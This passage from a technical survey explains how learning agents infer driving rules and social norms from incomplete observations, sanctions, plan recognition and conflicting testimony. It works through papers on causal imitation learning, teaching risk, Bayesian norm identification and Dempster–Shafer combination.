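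Etesami and Geiger ran two driving experiments. The first used highD, which contains drone recordings of German motorways. They selected pairs of cars in the same lane, less than 50 metres apart and travelling at 80 km/h or more, and predicted the following car's acceleration 1.5 seconds later. To imitate a different sensor, they multiplied the recorded speeds, distances and accelerations by a random matrix and added noise. With up to 20,000 training examples, their exact method gave more variable results than a simpler averaging method, but predicted better once it had enough data. This problem was easier than a missing indicator because the exact method assumes the matrix is invertible, so the sensor scrambles the information without losing any. They left indicators out of this test because highD does not record them, so they could not have checked the answers.

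The second experiment, a simulation, did include an indicator. The demonstrator saw the lead car's speed and its indicator, slowed by 5 km/h when the indicator was on, and otherwise kept its speed or accelerated. The recordings contained only noisy speed measurements. The imitator would have the demonstrator's sensors when it drove, so it only had to work out how the demonstrator had used the indicator. Etesami and Geiger narrowed down the possible policies by adding a constraint that, among other things, stopped the imitator from speeding up when the indicator was on. They present the simulation as validating their method, but the constraint supplies a good part of the rule the imitator was supposed to learn.

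A learner can sometimes match an expert without sensing every cue the expert uses. Zhang and colleagues proved an exact test of when this is possible for single decisions, given a causal diagram of the situation. The learner can be sure of matching the expert's results if and only if it can hold some of its own inputs fixed and leave no connection between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. The exits example fails this test because the signal affects both whether drivers yield and whether yielding was the right thing to do. In a simulated highway scene where the tail light did not affect the outcome directly, a learner could imitate the expert only by ignoring some of its data. An imitator that used just the front car's speed came within 0.002 of the expert's distribution of rewards, while one that also used the braking of a car to its left was off by 0.29. *Sequential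 Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to series of decisions, with the example of a driver who hears car horns that a purely visual dataset leaves out.

### Teaching risk

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from demonstrations to a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would score highly. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied what happens when the true reward depends on features that the learner can't sense. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w scaled so that their squares add up to 1. A matrix M converts the true features into what the learner senses. The teaching risk is then:

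ρ = the largest value of w · v, over all v with Mv = 0 and length at most 1

Here v is a feature change that the learner can't detect, so ρ is the most that an undetectable change of size 1 can reduce the reward. If the learner senses some features perfectly and others not at all, ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the features it can't sense.

Suppose that good driving depends on yielding to signals (weight 0.8), making progress (0.48) and giving a smooth ride (0.36). A learner that senses only progress has a teaching risk of √(0.8² + 0.36²), or about 0.88. Teaching it about smoothness lowers the risk to 0.8, while teaching it about signals lowers the risk to 0.36. Haug and colleagues' algorithm picks the available feature that lowers the risk most, which here is signals. They suggest that teaching a feature to a machine could mean installing a sensor.

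Their main theorem limits how far the learner's true performance can differ from the teacher's:

performance gap < ε/σ + ρ × D

ε measures how closely the learner matches the teacher as far as the learner can tell, and σ adjusts for how strongly its sensors register the features they do detect. D is the largest difference in total features between any two policies. If ε and ρ are both small, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the teacher. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they have no effect on ρ.

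Learners with a high teaching risk often did well in the experiments, and Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative. One reason is that ρ doesn't reflect correlations between features. On the first road, location predicts signals fairly well, so the learner does better than its teaching risk would suggest.

Imperfect demonstrations are sometimes better for such a learner than perfect ones. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards rising from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and a learner that senses only whether it is in the middle cell. An expert would go right and stay in the two best cells. As far as the learner can sense, it would match this behavior equally well by going left and staying in the two worst. If a teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the teacher gets less reward than the expert, but the worst the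 learner can do while matching the demonstration is alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left.

In 100 random grid worlds, each with 70 teachable features, choosing features by teaching risk worked much better than choosing them at random. It worked almost as well as simulating the learner's progress with every candidate feature, which took far longer. However, the teacher has to know the true weights and what the learner can sense.

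### Repairing the rule

The learner first needs a reason to suspect that a cue is missing, such as experts acting differently in what looks like the same situation. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose between two treatments according to blood pressure. If the records omit blood pressure, some doctors seem to be making mistakes. The paper's method finds the smallest adjustments to the reward that would make the experts' actions look right. In a simulated navigation task, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined the route and 2.7 when two did. The method estimates how much information might be missing but can't recover it. It also assumes that the experts acted almost optimally, which is risky for a norm learner because people break rules.

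The most direct fix is to give the learner a sensor for the cue it is missing. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, used CARLA, a driving simulator in which student cars learn from an expert program that can see through obstacles. Adding lidar and radar to a camera-only student raised its driving score on long routes from 43 to 54. They also limited the expert to what an earlier student could sense and made it more cautious where the student's perception was poor. With the same amount of data, the earlier student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1.

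Limiting what the expert sees can prevent it from teaching some norms, because it can't demonstrate a rule about signals it can't see. LEAD comes close to this problem with speed limits. Students see speed signs only some of the time, so the expert drives at the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower. A student can learn from this to keep pace with other cars without ever learning the limit.

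A proxy is an observable stand-in for the hidden cue. Suppose cars drift towards the lane line in 90% of encounters where they signal and 5% of those where they don't. On the first road, the rule "yield when the car ahead drifts" would be wrong in 9% of encounters near exits and 5.5% of those elsewhere. On the second road, it would be wrong in 6.5% of encounters. The rule still works there because drifting is correlated with signalling on both roads. Being near an exit is also a proxy for signalling, but only on the first road.

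Past behaviour can also serve as a proxy for cues that only the expert saw. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) use the history of each demonstration to infer what they can about these cues. The resulting policy averages over what the expert might have seen, so it is only a best approximation to the expert's rule.

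Intervention means changing something deliberately instead of waiting for it to vary. A test driver could switch an indicator on and off at random, both near exits and elsewhere, and log each setting. With the log, the learner would see that the drivers behind yielded whenever the indicator was on, near an exit or not. Without the log, it would still see them yield equally often in both places, so it would have to give up the exits rule, although it wouldn't know what to replace it with.

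Someone could also tell the learner why drivers yield. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) gave a robot arm demonstrations along with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop", and used a language model to work out which parts of the robot's data each instruction concerned. Their method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier language-based methods. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that identifies which features its demonstrations leave unclear and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

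Explaining the rule to a car that can't see signals won't let it see them, unlike the robot arm, which already had the laptop's position in its data. But the car would know that exits matter only because cars often signal there. It could then drive more cautiously on an unfamiliar road, and it would have no grounds for treating a driver who doesn't yield near an exit as a rule-breaker.

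## Observers that rely on punishment and observers that rely on knowledge of goals

Communities rarely explain all of their rules to newcomers, so an observer needs other evidence to tell a norm from a habit. Researchers have tried two main kinds, sanctions and what people avoid on the way to their goals. Sanctions help only an observer that can recognise them. To learn from what people avoid, an observer must know what their goals are and how else they could have reached them. Li and colleagues point out that compliant behaviour narrows the set of candidate norms, while sanctions are direct evidence of what a community treats as impermissible. Two observers of the same people could therefore learn different norms if one can detect rebukes and the other knows more about goals.

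### Working backwards from a rebuke

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, simulated a park where agents walk around, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few agents disapprove of littering and scold those who do it. A newcomer doesn't know the norm, but the researchers assume that it can recognise a scolding. It then works backwards:

1. It records the events it sees and who was involved in each.
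2. When one agent sanctions another, it extracts the last few events involving the two of them, such as "eat, litter, move".
3. It discards events that are common everywhere, such as moving, because they are unlikely to explain the sanction.
4. It searches the remaining episodes for events and sequences that appear in a large enough share of them. These are its candidate norms.
5. It asks a nearby agent about the candidates one by one and adopts any that the other agent confirms.

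The fourth step comes from data mining, where shops use similar methods to find products that customers buy together. In the paper's worked example, an observer has seen ten scoldings. The agents had both eaten and littered before each one, so the observer cannot tell from these episodes which action led to the scolding.

Requiring stronger evidence can make an observer discard the correct norm. In a simulation with 100 agents, four of which punished littering, one observer had seven candidate norms when it required an event or sequence to appear in 25% of episodes, and three when it required 50%. When it required 100%, it dropped the ban on littering, because littering appeared in only half of its episodes, and was left with only a ban on eating. The observer could have ruled out a ban on eating by noticing agents that ate without being scolded, but the algorithm searches only the episodes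 that end in a sanction.

The final step therefore matters a lot. Newcomers learned faster when they could ask any agent that held the norm, instead of only the punishers, who made up 4% of the population. But an agent that has wrongly adopted a ban on eating may then confirm it to others.

Norm learning also depended on what an agent could see and remember. In the paper's example, agents see only three cells in each direction, so newcomers in different parts of the park see different scoldings. In another experiment, agents moved between several societies. On average, about 80% of agents identified the local norm if they remembered the norms of societies they had visited, compared with about 50% of agents without such memories. An agent that remembered a norm could ask whether it still held without mining for it first.

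Agents regularly recheck their norms and delete those for which they find no recent sanctions. This is reasonable if a norm has lapsed, but it would also remove a norm that everyone obeys. Savarimuthu and colleagues also acknowledge that some sanctions come too late for an observer to connect them with the offence, such as a speeding fine that arrives days later. Even a prompt sanction may be hard to interpret. *Reading the Room* (2026), which is about how language models learn norms, notes that people often show disapproval through silence or avoidance, without indicating which rule someone broke.

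### Working out what people avoid

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013) describes an observer designed for communities where everyone complies. The observer doesn't need to see sanctions, but it needs a plan library, a collection of recipes for reaching goals. A recipe for flying somewhere might consist of buying a ticket, getting to the airport and boarding the plane, with further recipes for getting to the airport by bicycle, car or train.

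Plan recognition uses these recipes in reverse. An observer that sees someone buy a ticket and cycle to the airport can infer that they intend to fly. Oren and Meneguzzi compare this to parsing a sentence. Their recogniser works out which recipes could have produced a string of actions, much as a parser works out which grammar rules could have produced a string of words.

Once the observer knows the goal, it lists every other plan that would have achieved that goal from the same starting point. Suppose travellers from Aberdeen to Paris can change planes in London or Amsterdam, and all of them choose Amsterdam. The observer treats everything a traveller did as possibly obligatory and definitely not forbidden. It treats anything that appears only in the alternative plans, such as passing through London, as possibly forbidden. As it watches more journeys, it drops any obligation that some traveller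 didn't fulfil and any prohibition that some traveller ignored.

Here it would learn both a ban on London and an obligation to go through Amsterdam. With only two routes, these norms have the same effect, so no number of journeys could distinguish them. If an airline started flying direct, an agent that had learned only the ban would take the new flight, while one that had learned the obligation would still change in Amsterdam.

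A single violation breaks the basic method. If one traveller changes planes in London, the observer permanently deletes both norms, even if the next thousand travellers avoid London. To fix this, Oren and Meneguzzi propose counting the journeys that support each norm and those that contradict it, and keeping the norm if the ratio is above a threshold. With a threshold of 10, for example, a ban on London would survive if 19 travellers avoided the city and one didn't. However, their pseudocode never adds to the count against an obligation, so almost any step that somebody has taken once remains a candidate obligation. They note that the list of possible obligations grows with the amount of data.

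The paper reports little testing. In unpublished work, a simpler version of the method found the norms of a simulated road network when every driver complied, but it produced many false obligations when it had observed only a few journeys.

### What a wrong plan library does

An error in the plan library can lead the observer to infer the wrong norms even if its sensors are perfect and everybody complies. Suppose a building's lift is out of order. A robot that doesn't know this sees fifty visitors take the stairs to the second floor. Its plan library includes the lift as another way up, so it concludes that the lift is forbidden. A second robot with the same footage knows about the fault and has no reason to infer a ban. It would still list taking the stairs as a possible obligation, since everyone does it, but Oren and Meneguzzi hope to filter out obligations where people had no alternative.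 Watching more visitors would not help the first robot, because they would all take the stairs too.

A robot can also be unaware of an option that people have. If its plan library contains no plan that uses the back staircase, the robot cannot consider a ban on using it, however carefully visitors avoid it. If a visitor does use the staircase, the robot may fail to recognise the plan or may infer the wrong goal.

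The observer must also know the drawbacks of each option. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that all agents know, for example, that a certain road is full of potholes. An observer without this knowledge could think that an agent avoiding the potholes was obeying a rule.

Without a plan library, the observer cannot distinguish actions people avoid from actions they have no reason to take. For example, seeing nobody fry eggs in a reading room is little evidence of whether a rule forbids it. The observer could work out people's alternatives itself, as some simulated agents in grid worlds do, but it would still need an accurate model of what people can do.

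### Combining sanctions and goals

In 2016, researchers behind both methods combined them. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, represent behaviour as journeys through a graph, in which each node is a state and each link is an action. Their observer considers six types of norm, in three pairs:

- A journey must include node *n*, or must never include it.
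- Immediately after node *c*, an agent must go to *n*, or must not go there.
- At some point after *c*, an agent must reach *n*, or must never reach it.

The observer compares each candidate norm separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms. It uses the odds form of Bayes' rule and starts every candidate at odds of 0.5. It then updates the odds twice for each journey, once for the sanctions it saw and once for the route.

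For the sanctions, let *s* be the probability that a violation draws a sanction. Let *u* be the probability that someone punishes an agent at any given step for an unrelated reason, such as spite. The observer can't tell the two kinds of punishment apart. The likelihoods for one step are:

| Step | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the candidate norm | u + (1 − u) × s | (1 − u) × (1 − s) |
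| Does not violate it | u | 1 − u |

If there are no norms, no step is a violation and the bottom row always applies. Dividing the top row by the bottom row gives the likelihood ratios. An unpunished violation multiplies the odds of the norm by 1 − *s*, and a punished one multiplies them by [*u* + (1 − *u*) × *s*] / *u*. In the experiments *s* was about 0.98 and *u* was 0.01, so these factors were about 0.02 and 98. Steps that comply with the norm leave the odds unchanged.

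Compliance counts as evidence only through the route. With *c* as the share of agents who decide to comply, the likelihood of a route is:

P(route | norm) = c × (share of compliant plans that match the route) + (1 − c) × (share of all plans that match it)

If there is no norm, the likelihood is the share of all plans that match. In the example of the visitors on the stairs, with *c* at 0.99, the robot that believes the lift works gives each visitor a 0.995 probability of taking the stairs if the lift is forbidden and 0.5 if it isn't. Each visitor therefore nearly doubles the odds of a ban, and ten visitors raise them from 0.5 to almost 490. The robot that knows about the fault sees the stairs as the only plan, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. It also gets no evidence for an obligation to take the stairs, which is an improvement on the earlier method.

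The combined method still depends on the plan library. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that an observer that knows nothing about other agents' options may have to assume that those agents are like itself. A wheeled robot would then leave plans that use the stairs out of its library. The method skips the route update when no known plan fits, so the robot would learn nothing from the routes of people who climbed the stairs.

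A violation now multiplies a norm's odds by 1 − *c*, or 0.01 in this example, before the observer accounts for any sanction, so it no longer rules the norm out permanently. If two routes are equally attractive, seven compliant journeys are enough to offset one violation.

The two updates can also nearly cancel out. When 99% of agents comply, a punished violation multiplies the odds by 98 for the sanction and by 0.01 for the route, which leaves them almost unchanged. This is because few agents would take that route if the norm existed, and few would punish them for it if it didn't. If only 70% comply, the same event multiplies the odds by about 29. This fits the finding that seeing sanctions made more difference when violations were common. With 30% violations, it improved precision but lowered recall somewhat.

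### How accurate the combined method was

The test graph had 35 nodes and seven true norms, which the observer had to find among 1,932 candidates. Cranefield and colleagues measured how the observer would behave under the norms it inferred, because differently worded norms can have the same effect. Precision is the share of the observer's own plans that comply with the true norms. Recall is the share of plans that comply with the true norms that the observer would consider using. An observer that adopted far too many prohibitions would have low recall.

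The table gives the averages over 50 repetitions after 20 observed journeys, with precision first and recall second, in per cent.

| Probability of violation | Combined method | Sanction mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The combined method is clearly ahead, but the comparison favours it. The true norms came from its norm language, as Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge, and the simulated travellers chose their plans exactly as in its model. For plan recognition, Cranefield and colleagues set the threshold ratio at 0.5, which keeps a norm even if nearly twice as many journeys contradict it as support it, so it is not surprising that this observer ended up with about 26 norms and ruled out every compliant plan. A stricter threshold might have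 done better. They say that both rivals failed because they inferred many more norms than the combined method. That is true of plan recognition, but the sanction miner generally inferred fewer norms than the combined method.

The combined method is also not very accurate in absolute terms, since an observer with a precision of 65% would break the norms on about a third of its journeys. This may be partly due to the graph, which a later paper describes as a tree. In a tree, only one route connects any two nodes without doubling back, so compliant travellers may have had few chances to show what they were avoiding.

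### Ten violations and no rebuke

An invented example shows how much it matters whether an observer can see sanctions. Suppose people in a community rebuke 30% of violations. Two observers each assign a probability of 0.5 to talking being banned in the reading room. They see ten people talking there, and nobody rebukes any of them. To isolate the effect of sanctions, assume that neither observer has any idea how common talking would be with or without a ban.

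The first observer can see rebukes. If the ban exists, the probability that all ten violations go unpunished is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. If there is no ban, there is nothing to punish, so the probability is 1 (ignoring unrelated punishments). The observer's probability that the ban exists falls from 0.5 to about 0.03.

The second observer cannot see rebukes and knows that it can't. It would have recorded no rebukes whether or not any occurred, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its probability stays at 0.5. The two observers now disagree sharply even though both have reasoned correctly.

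An observer that can't see rebukes but believes it can would also lower its probability that the norm exists to 0.03, even if people had rebuked all ten talkers. An observer that knows it notices half of all rebukes would expect to see a rebuke after 15% of violations. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.85¹⁰, about 0.20, and its probability would fall to 0.16.

Observers with identical sensors can also disagree if they have different beliefs about how strictly the community enforces its norms. An observer from a more reserved culture might expect a rebuke after only 5% of violations. After seeing ten people talk without being punished, it would still assign the ban a probability of 0.37.

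A rebuke is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose an eleventh person talks and is rebuked, and unrelated punishments follow 1% of actions. The observer that sees everything multiplies its odds of a ban by about 31, bringing the probability from 0.03 back up to 0.46. An observer that looked away at that moment would remain almost certain that talking was allowed.

### Norms generated from a grammar

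The 2016 observer needs a complete list of candidate norms in advance, but no list can be complete if norms can have conditions of any length. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of parts. Each rule has a probability, and a norm's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules applied at each step in building it.

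Their grammar assigns probability 0.5 to there being no norm. It gives higher probability to obligations with short conditions than to those with long ones, and to norms that apply to any colour or shape than to more specific ones. It also penalises redundancy, because an exception that never makes a difference leaves the likelihood unchanged but requires extra choices, which lower the prior.

In the test task, a simulated robot arm had to clear five blocks into three zones. The only green block was square, so a ban on putting green squares in zone 1 fits every observation as well as a ban on putting any green block there. The choice between them therefore depends on the probabilities in the learner's grammar. If the grammar generates "any shape" with probability 1/2 and "square" with probability 1/6, the learner favours the general ban by three to one. A learner with these probabilities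 swapped would favour the specific ban by the same margin. The two learners would behave identically until they had to place a green block that wasn't square.

The grammar can generate infinitely many norms, so the observer cannot score them all. Instead, it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores them through a long series of random changes. The observer starts with a random norm. At each step, it picks a part of the current norm, generates a replacement for that part from the grammar, and either adopts the new norm or keeps the old one. It favours norms with high posteriors but sometimes accepts a less probable one so that the search doesn't get stuck. Over a long enough run, it visits each norm in proportion to its posterior.

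The true norm in the experiment was more complicated than any in the 2016 language. After putting a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could also go in zone 3. The observer saw no sanctions and had to infer the norm from the blocks and where the robot put them. When the robot ignored the norm in at most 25% of runs, the true norm or an equivalent one had the highest posterior probability. At higher rates, "no norm" was sometimes the better explanation. When the observer adopted the norm it had visited most often, precision ranged from 77% to 98% and recall from 88% to 98%.

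On the 2016 graph, the new method was about as good as the old one when violations were rare and slightly worse when they were common. Its main weakness was that separate searches didn't settle on the same distribution of norms. A standard measure of their disagreement should fall towards 1 as the searches get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. Two observers with the same grammar and the same evidence could therefore adopt different norms just because their random searches took different paths. Cranefield and Dhiman found it safer to choose the norm with the highest posterior score than the one the search visited most often.

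### The state of norm identification in 2026

These methods are still among the main options. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) treats Pinocchio as an agent that will do anything for a reward and Jiminy Cricket as an adviser who keeps it within the norms. The adviser needs to know the norms, so Alcaraz reviews ways of finding them and warns that observers may struggle to identify prohibitions when everyone complies. Agents that learn by trial and error avoid this problem, but they have to break norms to discover them.

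Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) also published the review as a separate paper, *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, which covers 35 studies from 2009 to 2024. They conclude that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which actions a community prohibits if nobody enforces the prohibitions, and they recommend combining several weak signals. Plan recognition can help, but in open-ended settings a suitable plan library may not exist.

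The evidence for most of these methods is thin. Of the 35 studies, six report no experiments and 13 use only toy examples. None uses audio or video, so they provide little evidence of how well a robot with real sensors would do. For example, a robot in a real park would have to tell an angry shout from a friendly one. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a sanction is difficult, and they assume in their simulation that agents can do it.

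Alcaraz objects that inverse reinforcement learning makes it hard to check which norms a system has learned, and that many recent methods don't separate a norm from the context in which it applies. He also notes that some methods can't distinguish people's many personal rules from the norms of the group. A robot that watched only a few people could easily mistake one person's habits for group norms.

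Only two of the 35 studies used large language models. Alcaraz and colleagues expect these models to make it easier for different kinds of agents to tell each other about norms. For a newcomer, asking another agent is safer than trial and error and can reveal prohibitions that nobody breaks. But the agent that answers may have learned the wrong norm, so the newcomer has to decide how much to trust it.

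## Hearers who trust the same speakers differently

A newcomer who asks about a norm has to judge how much to trust the answer. Olson and Forbus (2024) develop a theory of how to do this in *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions*, using the example of a visitor to the island of an invented people, the Flarps. The visitor's friend Mary, who has just moved there, whispers in the library that people don't have to wear shoes in public. Later, in a coffee shop, the visitor watches a boss scold a barista named Demarcus, who then yells at a customer to put on their shoes. The visitor has to work out what the Flarps as a group think about wearing shoes in public.

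An observer that learns from sanctions would treat the yell as strong evidence, because it is a rebuke. The visitor gives it little weight, because a man whose boss has just scolded him might yell it whether or not he believed it. Olson and Forbus want the learner to infer people's beliefs and not just their behaviour, since someone can think an action is wrong without ever scolding anyone for it. Their paper gives proofs and worked examples but tests no agents.

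### From two statements to one norm

In the theory, an action in a given context has exactly one of three statuses: obligatory, forbidden or optional. Demarcus's order fits only "obligatory". Mary's remark rules out "obligatory" but fits both "forbidden" and "optional", because people also don't have to wear shoes in a place that forbids them. The hearer can therefore put mass (a portion of belief) on those two statuses as a pair. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) gives another example of ambiguous evidence. A child at a restaurant sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. Throwing shells there might be optional or obligatory.

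The visitor trusts Mary to degree 0.9, so her remark puts 0.9 on "not required" (optional or forbidden) and leaves 0.1 on the set of all three statuses. The visitor trusts Demarcus to degree 0.3, so his order puts 0.3 on "obligatory" and leaves 0.7 on the set of all three.

Dempster's rule combines the two. It multiplies every mass from one speaker by every mass from the other and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common:

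m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B), over all A and B whose overlap is C] / (1 − K)

K is the total of the products whose sets have nothing in common. For Mary and Demarcus, the products are:

| | Demarcus reliable (0.3) | Demarcus unreliable (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mary reliable (0.9) | 0.27, contradiction | 0.63, not required |
| Mary unreliable (0.1) | 0.03, obligatory | 0.07, uncommitted |

The speakers contradict each other, so they can't both be reliable. The rule therefore discards the 0.27 for that case and divides the other products by 0.73 so that they add up to 1. The visitor ends with about 0.86 on "not required", 0.04 on "obligatory" and 0.10 uncommitted, which gives "not required" an uncertainty interval of [0.86, 0.96].

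To act on this, the visitor must decide whether the claim is true. Olson and Forbus count a claim as true if the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9. They admit this threshold is arbitrary; it could be lower for a gullible hearer or higher for a sceptical one. The midpoint here is 0.91, so the visitor concludes that the Flarps don't require shoes, but still doesn't know whether they forbid them. If a third islander, also trusted to degree 0.9, said that wearing shoes was fine, the visitor would assign 0.78 to "optional".

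The idea behind the calculation is much older than Dempster. Shafer traces it to George Hooper, a bishop who in the seventeenth century imagined witnesses who are reliable only some of the time. Hooper's rule for hearsay was to multiply the reliabilities along the chain. If Mary were only repeating what a neighbour had told her, and the visitor trusted both of them to degree 0.9, her remark would support "not required" to degree 0.81.

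### A second visitor

Suppose a second visitor hears the same words but trusts Mary to degree 0.5 and Demarcus to degree 0.8. The contradiction now takes up 0.40 of the total weight, and dividing the rest by 0.60 gives the opposite result.

| | Trust in Mary | Trust in Demarcus | Not required | Obligatory | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visitor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
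| Second visitor | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The first visitor would take their shoes off, and the second would think this broke a rule. Under the paper's strict threshold, however, the second visitor would withhold judgement, because the midpoint for "obligatory" is only 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the two would hold opposite norms.

In this model, hearing from more islanders can drive the two visitors further apart. If they hear ten different people, five in Mary's position and five in Demarcus's, and keep the same levels of trust, the first visitor's belief in "not required" rises above 0.999, while the second's belief in "obligatory" rises to 0.99. Each visitor takes the speakers they distrust to be insincere, and neither can discover that they have misjudged who is sincere.

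### Judging other people's honesty by one's own

Olson and Forbus propose that these levels of trust come from the hearer's own honesty. In their "As Reliable as Me" hypothesis, hearers estimate how likely a speaker is to tell the truth by asking how often they would tell the truth in the speaker's position. The first visitor might be frank with friends and timid at work, while the second might often fib to friends to put them at ease but never let a boss dictate their opinions. Their backgrounds would then influence which norm they learn, even if neither had a prior opinion about shoes.

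The hypothesis is plausible as psychology, but it is a poor way to find out who is honest. It makes trust depend on the hearer and the situation, not the speaker, so a habitual liar would distrust an island of honest people. Olson's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), considers checking Demarcus's words against his behaviour, such as whether he wears shoes himself, but rejects this because behaviour doesn't always match belief. It often does, though, and if Demarcus were barefoot, that would surely be some evidence that he didn't mean what he yelled.

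Machines have an additional problem because they have no memories of being timid in front of a boss. Olson and Forbus acknowledge this "cold start problem" and suggest that giving agents needs and desires like ours might help.

A speaker's knowledge matters as well as her honesty. Mary has just arrived, so she could be sincere and still be wrong about the Flarps. The theory ignores this possibility by assuming that anything a member believes is a belief of the group.

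That assumption causes more trouble when a community is divided. In the survey behind the two library robots, 42% of people said talking was permitted. Suppose a hearer trusted everyone to degree 0.9 and heard 42 people say talking was permitted and 58 say it was forbidden. Dempster's rule would put all but about 10⁻¹⁶ of the hearer's belief on a prohibition. The robots' weighted average would have been near 0.42, which describes what people think much better. Dempster's rule treats every disagreement as a sign that somebody is unreliable, so it can't represent a community whose members sincerely disagree.

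### Five axioms and a modified rule

Olson and Forbus didn't choose Dempster's rule for its own sake. They started from five axioms that they think any method of combining testimony should satisfy:

1. **Conjunctive pooling.** The method looks for what the statements have in common, so speakers who agree strengthen each other's claims.
2. **Commutativity.** Meeting Demarcus before Mary makes no difference.
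3. **Associativity.** It makes no difference how the hearer groups the statements, which allows them to learn as they go.
4. **Idempotence.** Going over the same statement again has no effect.
5. **Non-dictatorship.** No speaker's statement completely overrides another's.

The library robots' update fails the second axiom because it gives later answers more influence. Dempster's rule satisfies the first three axioms but fails the other two. If the visitor combined Mary's remark with itself, their belief in "not required" would rise from 0.9 to 0.99, even though they had heard nothing new. If they trusted Mary completely, her remark would leave no mass on "obligatory" or on the full set, and Demarcus's order would have no effect.

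The modified rule deals with dictatorship by adding doubt. Whenever a statement leaves nothing uncommitted, the hearer moves a small amount, 0.1 by default, to the full set of statuses and scales down the rest. Oddly, this means that complete trust in Mary gives her less influence than near-complete trust. A visitor who trusts her to degree 0.99 keeps that level of trust and ends up with 0.99 on "not required", while one who trusts her completely has their trust cut to 0.9 and ends up with 0.86. The rule also protects minority views only weakly, because the formal axiom requires only that a speaker's claim keep some mass above zero. In the example with ten islanders, the first visitor satisfies the axiom with about 0.00005 left on "obligatory".

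To make combination idempotent, the hearer records which statements went into each combined belief. If one belief includes all the statements behind another, the hearer keeps the fuller one. If the two have no statements in common, the hearer applies Dempster's rule. If they overlap only in part, the modified rule gives no result.

This gap matters when learners share what they know. Suppose one visitor has heard Mary and Demarcus, and another has heard Demarcus and the librarian. They can't merge their conclusions, because both include Demarcus, so they would have to go back to the separate statements. The gap also breaks associativity, which Olson and Forbus list among the axioms their rule satisfies. Combining Mary's remark with Demarcus's order and then adding the second visitor's conclusion gives no answer, but combining Demarcus's order with that conclusion and then adding Mary's remark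 works. Olson notes in the thesis that the separate parts can probably be recovered, but leaves this for future work.

The library robots could end up with contradictory norms. Olson and Forbus's main proof shows that the hearer in their paper can't, as long as the threshold is above 0.5. A claim's midpoint exceeds 0.5 only if the hearer believes the claim more strongly than its negation. If "obligatory" and "forbidden" both passed, the hearer would have to believe each more strongly than the other, which is impossible. They also prove that a hearer who accepts "obligatory" will accept "permitted", as ordinary deontic logic requires.

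These guarantees apply to one hearer and one action at a time. Two hearers can still contradict each other, as the two visitors do, and one hearer's beliefs about different actions can be inconsistent. The second limit is intentional. People may think that harming others is forbidden and know that war involves harm without concluding that war is forbidden, and a theory of what people believe shouldn't imply that they have drawn that conclusion.

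### When speakers contradict each other almost completely

Dempster's rule discards contradictions and rescales the rest, which can produce strange results when little remains. Lotfi Zadeh gave the standard example in his 1984 review of Shafer's book for AAAI's magazine. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. A second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Combining these with Dempster's rule gives a tumour a probability of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

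The same thing can happen with norms. Suppose one islander's testimony about shoes supports "obligatory" with weight 0.99 and "optional" with weight 0.01, and another's supports "forbidden" with weight 0.99 and "optional" with weight 0.01. A hearer who combined the two using Dempster's rule would become certain that shoes are optional.

A defender can reply that the problem is the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, and if both were right, only the tumour is left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the hearer starts with equal priors and treats the doctors' figures as independent likelihoods. The remedy is to allow for the possibility that a source is wrong, and Shafer's original book already included a way to discount evidence before combining it.

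The modified rule includes this remedy, and Olson and Forbus say it fixes cases like Zadeh's. With the default doubt of 0.1, combining the two islanders' testimony gives a sensible result of 0.47 for "obligatory", 0.47 for "forbidden", 0.01 for "optional" and 0.05 uncommitted. But the rule adds doubt only when the hearer has left none. If the hearer had already reserved 0.00001 of each islander's mass for doubt, taking it from their main claim, the rule would add nothing and "optional" would still get 0.84. A minimum level of doubt for every speaker would avoid both this problem and the odd penalty for trusting Mary completely. Reporting K, which is 0.9999 in Zadeh's example, would also help by warning that the sources almost entirely contradict each other.

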